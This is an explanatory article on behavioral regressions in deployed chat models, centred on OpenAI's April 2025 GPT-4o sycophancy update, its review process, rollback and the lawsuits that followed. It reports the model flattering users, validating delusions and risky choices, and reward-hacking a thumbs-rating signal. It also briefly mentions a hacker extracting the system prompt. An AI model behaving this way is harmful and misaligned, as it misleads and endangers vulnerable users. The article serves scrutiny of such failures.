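# Behavioral regressions from rapid updates to deployed chat models

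## How a deployed chat model is changed, and when a change is a regression

A behavioral regression is an unintended change for the worse, caused by an update, in how a deployed chat model treats its users. Chat models are the language models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companies keep updating them long after launch. Most updates aim at something users would want, such as shorter answers or fewer factual errors, but some also make the model worse. In the best documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. This fault is usually called sycophancy, the tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

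OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). By August 2026 the figure was 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). With that many users, a fault that affects one in a thousand reaches a million people in a week.

Reviewers compare two versions. The production model is the one now serving users, and the candidate is the updated version under review for release.

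### What can change under one name

A person who picks "GPT-6" from a menu gets a model and the system around it, and OpenAI can change any part of either without changing the name. OpenAI logs such changes in its *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes*, and most of the dates below come from them.

One model name can cover several versions of the weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets. GPT-4o kept its name through six dated updates. In August 2026 OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation but left the old version running in Work and Codex, its products for long tasks and for programming, so the name covered two models at once. "GPT-6" in the chat window also refers to more than one model. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and users on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive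 Answers*.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation, and it can be edited without training the model. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on 12 May 2025 so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. On 22 January 2026 it edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers at once, to make the default personality more conversational. For Thinking models, which reason before answering, the company also sets the reasoning time. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two of the reasoning-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers.

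ChatGPT personalizes its replies using memory, a store of facts and past chats. On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version of memory that updates automatically. These updates leave the model's weights the same but change the text the model receives before answering, and that text differs between users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A tester using an account with no stored memory would presumably miss those cases.

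Routing decides which model answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had been sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, and in October 2025 it began sending many of them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. In December 2025 it stopped moving free users automatically to a reasoning model, and in September 2026 it did the same for its Plus and Pro plans, except where safety called for a switch. The surrounding software also changes. Since 22 April 2026 the Fast answers feature has handled some common questions without using memory or past chats, and since 21 August ChatGPT has taken better account of the user's local time.

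A user who notices that answers have become curter cannot tell which of these parts changed, and the official notes do not always identify it. In its entry for 10 February 2026, OpenAI promised better "response style and quality" from GPT-5.2 Instant but did not name the part it had changed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, added only that it was "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

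### Post-training and reward signals

The effects of changing the weights are the hardest to foresee, because nobody writes the new behavior down in advance. It comes from post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how it answers. OpenAI described two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

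The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for different qualities of an answer. OpenAI takes into account whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behavior that results. OpenAI has not published a formula, but the simplest way to write such a combination is a weighted sum:

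R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight on that signal.

Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse which answer training favors. In an invented example with two signals, accuracy and user approval, whose weights add up to 1, a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2 on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70. Above 0.375, training pushes the model toward flattery, even if accuracy still has the larger weight and flattery itself is not one of the signals.

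OpenAI's engineers often test many minor adjustments independently, combine them into a single model, and then evaluate that model for launch. In the invented example, suppose two teams each propose a change that raises the weight on approval by 0.2, starting from zero. Each change passes its own test because the candid answer still scores higher at 0.2, but together they raise the weight to 0.4 and the model starts to flatter. Separate tests therefore can't show that a combination is safe, and the evaluation of the combined model has to catch any interactions between the changes. If the combined model misbehaves, the earlier results give little guidance about which change to remove.

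### What counts as a regression

A small case from June 2025 fits the definition well. OpenAI had updated o4-mini, a reasoning model, to improve the length of its responses. Less than a week later it returned users to the earlier version, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The company wanted better-sized answers and got more flagged content along with them. (It did not say what the flagged content was.)

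An outage is not a behavioral regression, because the service fails but the model's behavior toward the user doesn't change. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a rise in GPT-5.2 Thinking's streaming errors, which are failures to send the answer to the user's screen. Ordinary error counts usually show such failures.

A change the company meant to make is not a regression just because some users dislike it. Axios, in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), reported that users had grown strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and had openly rebelled when it changed. Preferences about tone can also reverse over time. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 after complaints that it was too formal, adding openers such as "Good question", according to Fla, in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses*. Fourteen months later OpenAI set out to reduce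 flattering language in GPT-6, and Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* said this kind of opener should disappear. Identifying a regression therefore requires knowing what the company intended, not only what users complained about. Intended changes and regressions can also happen together. In the reasoning-time change of 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light settings on purpose and the Extended setting by mistake.

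A fault that the production model already had is not a regression either. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it warned that the new version would have occasional drops in audio quality, which were a regression because they came with the update. It also warned that rare hallucinations of sounds resembling advertisements or background music would persist, but these were not a regression because the previous version had them too.

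The update of 29 October 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers, and average length fell by about 12% on a set of health questions, according to Infobae. But the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six measures OpenAI used. Its length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8. On a mental health test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's score was about as uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, which is more than chance would usually produce.

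OpenAI presumably did not set out to raise the error rate, but it published these results on the day of the update, so it knew about the increase and accepted it. The increase still counts as an unintended regression if "unintended" means "not among the aims of the update". This definition is more useful than one that excludes known side effects, which would let a company reclassify a regression as intended just by measuring it. The
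 choice of baseline also affects whether the update looks like a regression. The new version made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, but more than the production model, which is the relevant comparison. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether the reduction in flattery justified the loss of accuracy, because OpenAI's note gave no comparative results for flattery.

### How often the model changes

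The *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-4o on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. The updates came 22, 78, 70, 57 and 29 days apart, an average of 51. OpenAI counted five "major" updates focused on personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024, one fewer than the notes list.

Changes came much faster in early 2026. The notes list seven changes to tone or reasoning time between 10 January and 16 March, about one every 11 days. The table continues to the end of October, counting each later change to the main chat models.

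| Date in 2026 | Change | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Less reasoning time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | – |
| 22 January | New personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant | 12 |
| 3 February | Another small cut in Standard reasoning time | 12 |
| 4 February | Extended reasoning time back at its earlier level | 1 |
| 10 February | More measured tone in GPT-5.2 Instant | 6 |
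| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats | 21 |
| 16 March | Fewer teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant | 13 |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant as the new default | 50 |
| 28 May | More natural style, fewer bullet points | 23 |
| 24 June | Better handling of advice and follow-up questions | 27 |
| 6 August | Chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-5.6 Luna for free users | 43 |
| 7 October | GPT-6 in chat | 62 |
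| 29 October | Shorter, less flattering GPT-6 for free users | 22 |

The average interval is 24 days over the whole period and 38 days after 16 March. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an outside copy of the model notes that runs to 16 November, lists no later change to the chat model's tone. The entries for 10 to 13 November in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its product notes, don't list one either.

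A broader count could also include changes to memory (15 January and 4 June), routing (14 September) and surrounding software (22 April and 21 August), as well as new reasoning models (5 March and 9 July) and the smaller models that take over or serve free users in some modes (18 March, 9 April and 6 July). That makes 23 dates in 292 days, or about one every 13 days. Someone else might add or drop a few entries, but a weekly rate would require nearly twice as many.

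These counts cover only what OpenAI chose to log, and the logs are incomplete. The model notes omit the updates of 24 June and 6 August, as well as the warmer GPT-5 of August 2025. The *ChatGPT release notes* omit the change of tone on 29 October, even in a copy that has entries for 30 October. The logs also don't list every candidate that OpenAI tried on a small share of users or rejected before release, though reviewers have to spend time on those too.

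"Weekly" therefore overstates how often ChatGPT changed on average, but it is about right for the busiest stretch. The notes list six changes dated from 10 January to 10 February 2026, counting one to memory, or one every six days. Some applied only to certain plans or settings, so a single user may not have encountered them all, but the company's reviewers had to deal with every one.

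## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's default model was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released on 27 March. OpenAI began replacing it with an update on 24 April, finished on 25 April, and had returned all users to the March version by late on 29 April. The company published two explanations within the next few days. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) expected people to cite the second as one of the best summaries of how AI companies make release decisions.

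*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The investigation and OpenAI's own account agree on the main events but differ on how specific the warnings were before release.

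### From Thursday to Tuesday

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe meant to improve science, coding or vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company tried the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety on some users. For the update, it chose a version that staff called HH, which was to replace the March version, GG.

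Altman announced the release on X on Friday 25 April, writing that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no new benchmark results, on the grounds that the improvements were hard to quantify. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at the company, called it the fastest update OpenAI had ever shipped for the main GPT-4o line. (The release notes show a shorter gap between updates in 2024, so he may have meant something other than the time between releases.)

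Complaints began right away. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman said that day that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported.

The first fix went out late on Sunday and changed only the system prompt. OpenAI had not published the old or new prompt, but Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing both. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the two on his blog and found that the new prompt instead told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

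A new prompt was quick to deploy but didn't change the model's weights. According to The Decoder (2025), Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and prompting alone won't easily undo it.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). By late Tuesday the older version was running for everyone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. Lambert estimated that the episode lasted about three and a half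 days, but a paying user who received the update on Thursday and lost it on Tuesday had it for closer to five, with the new system prompt in place for the last day or two.

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, had a similar fault. Altman had complained on Sunday about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that these included GG. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost the March gains in math, science and coding. On 2 May the company described GG only as having "more balanced responses". The rollback therefore removed only whatever flattery HH had added. A review that compared HH only with GG would also have understated how far the model had drifted since January.

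### The release note and what users saw

In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI said it had improved when the model saved memories and how it solved problems in science and math. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which would make the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The company hoped users would find GPT-4o more intuitive and effective.

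Over the following weekend, users posted examples of blatant flattery. Nolan described a screenshot in which someone claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The blogger Tim Urban pasted in chapters of his manuscript for feedback and reported that he now felt like Mark Twain. A Reddit user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "genius" and, by the user's account, advised him to put $30,000 into it. Willison picked this as his favorite example and noted that the user had also shared the prompt, so others could try it while the model was still live.

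Screenshots like these show what the model could do, but not how often it did it. People post the most absurd answers they get, and some of the prompts were jokes. OpenAI did not publish a rate for sycophantic answers before or after the update. On 2 May it confirmed that, besides complimenting users, the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected user reports of these more serious problems. In one, ChatGPT praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

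The note's phrase "more proactive" was a favorable but not exactly false description of something OpenAI's own testers had noticed in HH, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was too eager to keep the conversation going. But the note did not mention that OpenAI had changed the rewards used in training, or that user ratings had played a part. OpenAI later conceded that its release notes had lacked enough information. It also said that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle one, which seems somewhat inconsistent with Altman's post on the day of the update.

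OpenAI had written in its own rules, the Model Spec, that the assistant should act as a firm sounding board for ideas "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". The company could therefore recognize the April behavior as a fault without settling whether users like flattery.

### The stated cause

OpenAI's public explanation changed twice within a week. On Monday McLaughlin wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". For a day or two, many people blamed the system prompt's line about matching the user's vibe. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that this line was not the cause, and other observers had seen it in the prompt long before the update. On Tuesday OpenAI said instead, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without considering how people's use of ChatGPT develops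 over time.

In its Friday 2 May explanation of how the update was trained, OpenAI wrote that it had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. The only example it gave in any detail was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

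In the earlier invented example the two weights added up to 1, so raising the weight on approval lowered the weight on accuracy. A new signal can also weaken an old one whose weight stays the same. Suppose that a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.2 on the primary signal, which has a weight of 1, and that the flattering answer wins by 0.5 on thumbs ratings. With a weight of v on the thumbs ratings, the flattering answer comes out ahead overall once

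0.5v > 0.2, that is, v > 0.4.

A supplementary signal could therefore determine the outcome in close cases. These numbers are also invented, and OpenAI has not disclosed what its primary signal measures.

Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict the thumbs rating a user would give, because a standard reward model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers, while a thumbs rating applies to a single answer. He thought this model had probably been too easy to exploit, meaning that GPT-4o could raise its score by pleasing people in ways that did not help them. This is an informed guess from someone outside the company, but it points to a real weakness in thumbs data, since a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer usually never sees the candid one.

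The Hill and Valentino-DeVries account is simpler. Teams met in an impromptu war room on the Monday, examined what had gone into HH and "discovered the culprit": they had given too much weit in training to exchanges that users liked. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, had similarly said in a Reddit Q&A that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. OpenAI itself described the feedback signal as one of several changes that mattered in combination, and never explained how fresher data might make a model flatter people.

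The two accounts could both be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the thumbs signal alone caused the problem, lowering its weight would have been enough. If the combination of changes caused it, OpenAI would also need to test the other changes together, with and without the signal. An obvious way to find out is to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compare how much each version flatters users. Neither account mentions such an experiment, so the thumbs signal is better described as the most likely cause than as the established one.

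It is also unclear how new the reliance on user approval was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But in its post of 29 April, the company had described them as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. The Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* suggests that the reliance was older. According to excerpts posted by ziyunli, people involved in training said that GPT-4o had learned in large part from users' choices between two answers shown side by side, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. GPT-4o's success led engineers to keep relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If that is right, the April update increased an existing reliance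 on user approval, and that earlier reliance would also help to explain why GG was too flattering.

### What each review step showed

OpenAI described four kinds of checks that a candidate model goes through before release, starting with offline evaluations. These cover math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful a model will be. OpenAI said the April candidate's results "generally looked good", including those on the tests of behavior, but it published no scores. In hindsight, it judged that the evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

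None of them measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it (a test whose result counts in the decision to release). Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as mirroring (a model copying the user's manner) and emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law listed two public sets of test questions. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them.

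The safety evaluations could block a launch. They focused on direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress over time, and they rarely decided a launch. The company did not report separate safety results for this update, but the candidate must have passed, because OpenAI runs live experiments only after its safety checks, and HH had been among the top scorers on safety. Tests built around misuse would probably not include a conversation in which someone asks whether to quit a job and gets enthusiastic encouragement, since that person is not malicious. OpenAI's two most demanding checks cover severe risks, such as bioweapons, and deliberate attempts to break the model. It reserves the first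 for potentially frontier models and the second for those models and risky new products, so a routine personality update probably got neither.

Expert testers came closest to detecting the update's sycophancy. Before each launch, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to the candidate model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

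Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more precise warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found that HH felt off. According to the article, HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. In the article's chronology, all of this came before the release.

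The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI meant only that sycophancy was not on the testers' formal list of things to look for. The company did admit to having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The difference affects how one judges the decision, because a manager can do little with a vague sense that something is off. A named fault that the Model Spec already prohibits could have prompted a quick test of a few dozen conversations. The newspaper's version has several sources and more detail, and OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound faint, but an outsider can't settle the matter without the Slack messages.

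The last check was the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared it with the production model on thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI later concluded that the test "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was.

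There was a further problem that OpenAI did not mention. The update had introduced thumbs ratings as a training reward, and thumbs ratings were also among the measures in the A/B test. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have become more useful. So the A/B test was not an independent check on the change that most needed one. The way OpenAI narrowed its candidates may have made this worse. If flattery raises approval even slightly, then picking the best-liked of several versions tends to pick one of the more flattering. (Why approval and flattery go together is a research question of its own.)

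### The decision to ship

OpenAI said it had to choose between trusting its good evaluation and A/B test results and holding back the update based only on its testers' "subjective flags." It released the update because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

Lambert had some sympathy with the decision. He estimated that the review produced hundreds of signals, nearly all favorable. He wrote that slightly odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. Researchers are also trained to improve measurable scores, and routinely overruling those scores on instinct has drawbacks, since testers can be wrong and a blocked update may contain improvements that people want, as HH presumably did.

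This defense is weak because the favorable results had little bearing on the fault in question. A model's math score is about the same whether or not it flatters people. The A/B result was misleading on this point, because a flattering model is more likely to win such a test than a candid one. Even many such results do not outweigh a relevant one, and the testers were the only people in the process judging how the model treated its users. OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to check what they had noticed, without having to trust them over the numbers.

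A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI wanted a flattering model because it would keep people coming back. Lambert reported that some well-respected people in AI believed the change was intentional. He disagreed, and said that those who lead behavior training at AI companies did not have user retention "remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that by April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. These accounts could both be true if the people choosing between candidate models gave weight to retention but the people training them did not. Neither account shows that anyone at OpenAI asked for more flattery, and the speed of the rollback is some evidence against it.

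OpenAI has not said who made the final decision or what results a candidate needed to pass. Georgetown Law listed both as open questions in July 2025. The employees quoted in the Times account don't name a decision-maker either.

### Two posts and a list of commitments

In a short post on 29 April, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed short-term feedback. It promised to refine its training and system prompts, build more guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before release, and expand its evaluations. It also discussed giving users more control, such as a choice of default personalities. The post did not mention reward signals, the A/B test or the testers' doubts, and a reader would have thought that nobody at the company had noticed anything before launch. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

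Three days later the company published a post with most of the missing details, including the dates of the rollout, the suspected cause, the checks and their results, and the decision to overrule its testers. Willison compared the post to a good postmortem of a service outage, in which engineers explain what broke and why. The comparison fits, but the post left out the numbers that such reports often contain. It also omitted the role of daily return rates and the complaint that the restored version was itself too flattering, both of which the Times investigation made clearer.

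OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and it made six broader commitments.

- It would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could each block a release, even on the strength of proxy measures or testers' impressions, and even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could give direct feedback before launch.
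- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments.
- It would get better at measuring whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce its updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations.

The first commitment bears most directly on the April update. Under it, OpenAI could have blocked HH because of the testers' doubts, even without a score to support them. But the commitment only allows the company to block a release and includes no rule for when it should. OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to object or who would have to answer them. The third, fourth and fifth commitments describe a direction of improvement but include no criteria for judging when they have been fulfilled.

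Outsiders can check the sixth by comparing the release notes with changes in the product, but they need OpenAI's help to check most of the others. Georgetown Law found at the end of July that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

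## What harm followed, and what can be traced to the update

HH, the April version of GPT-4o, was live for about five days at most. Users posted many alarming answers from it, but it is often unclear whether the person who received an answer was in real trouble or testing the model.

### Answers from the days of the update

Some of the best-known examples came from tests. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Another invented a story about diverting a trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that this was not "wrong". These tests hurt nobody, but they are good evidence of how the model behaved, because someone who really had an eating disorder could have typed the same request.

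The evidence that the model praised a user for stopping medication is weaker. Georgetown Law quoted the reply, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", from a user's report, but did not identify the user or confirm that anyone had stopped taking medication. Another user reported that after an hour GPT-4o was insisting the user was "a divine messenger from God". Georgetown Law also mentioned an allegation that the model had supported a terrorist plan. Any of these accounts could be genuine, a test or an invention, and none describes what happened to the user afterwards.

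### Before and after HH

The name "GPT-4o" covers HH, the versions before it, and the model that stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, so blaming "GPT-4o" for what happened, as people often do, doesn't identify a specific version. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) gives the removal date.

Signs of trouble appeared before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI didn't release GG, the March version, until March 27, so most of these emails were probably about the January version or an earlier one.

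The rollback returned users to GG, which was also too flattering. A rollback reloads an older set of weights, including any faults that training had already put into them. In a hypothetical example, 10% of answers are flattering in the January version, 20% in GG and 40% in HH. Users complain about the jump to 40%. The rollback halves the rate and the complaints die down, but the model still flatters twice as often as it did in January. Going back to the January version would remove both increases, but a company that has never measured flattery in its older versions can't tell which of them is safe to restore.

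(*The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the version of November 2024 as the one OpenAI restored. That would have undone the March changes as well, but it conflicts with the inside accounts of a return to GG.)

### The lawsuits

In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. In June, IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) had already reported at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, so the two counts probably used different criteria.

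Seven of the suits were filed together on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week before the May 2024 launch. Their claim is therefore that GPT-4o was defective from the start, regardless of what the April update changed.

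The dates in the complaints also suggest that HH was not the cause. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death on 2 July 2025. That period began before GPT-4o existed, and HH was live for about five of its roughly 550 days. Zane Shamblin started using ChatGPT in October 2023 and took his own life in July 2025 after more than four hours of conversation with GPT-4o, according to Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o*.

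Sam Nelson's parents allege that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT encouraged him to combine two drugs without telling him that the mixture would probably kill him, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Christian Madison died on 9 June 2025. Her family alleges that GPT-4o had convinced her it was her God and that she had to die, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself. His son said ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions for months, and Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges* quotes some of the messages. Bowen Wan died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model drew up a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors.

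All of these deaths came after the rollback, Wan's by more than nine months. HH therefore can't have produced the last answers these people received, though it may have produced some of the earlier ones. Other suits are harder to link to a particular version. A woman who sued in April 2026 alleges that her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits without naming any version.

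OpenAI disputes that it is to blame. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, it argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In response to the Nelson suit, it said the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". It called the Wan case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations. These two replies imply that versions differ in safety, but they don't identify which version of GPT-4o either person was using.

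### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week and asked clinicians to compare answers from GPT-4o and a newly updated GPT-5. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Altman gave earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

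| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't simply be added up. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI itself warned, because a detector looking for something rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an invented example, suppose that only 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.046% of everyone else. It would flag

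0.8 × 0.03% + 0.046% ≈ 0.07%

of users, more than twice the true share. OpenAI gave no error rates for its detector in the post.

Even perfectly accurate figures would not show the effect of the April update. They cover October, six months after the rollback, when the default model was GPT-5, and OpenAI published no matching figures for March or April. They also count people who show signs of distress whatever the cause, and many people would have psychosis or suicidal thoughts even if ChatGPT did not exist. OpenAI could learn more by running the same detector on conversations from before, during and after HH's five days. Among that spring's 500 million weekly users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% would mean 35,000 more people.

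The clinicians' comparison is better evidence of how the model behaved. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to deliberately difficult conversations and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings suggest that GPT-4o handled such conversations worse than the October version of GPT-5, but OpenAI did not specify which version of GPT-4o they rated. The August version of GPT-5 also had this problem. In an automated test of mental health conversations, it behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version.

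### GPT-4o against later models

Researchers outside OpenAI have made similar comparisons. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study from the City University of New York (CUNY) and King's College London, tested GPT-4o and four later models with the same 116-turn conversation. A researcher played a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then sent each model a set of worrying messages, such as one about a plan to stop psychiatric medication. They sent twelve of these messages three times, once with none of the earlier conversation, once with its first 50 turns, and once with all of it.

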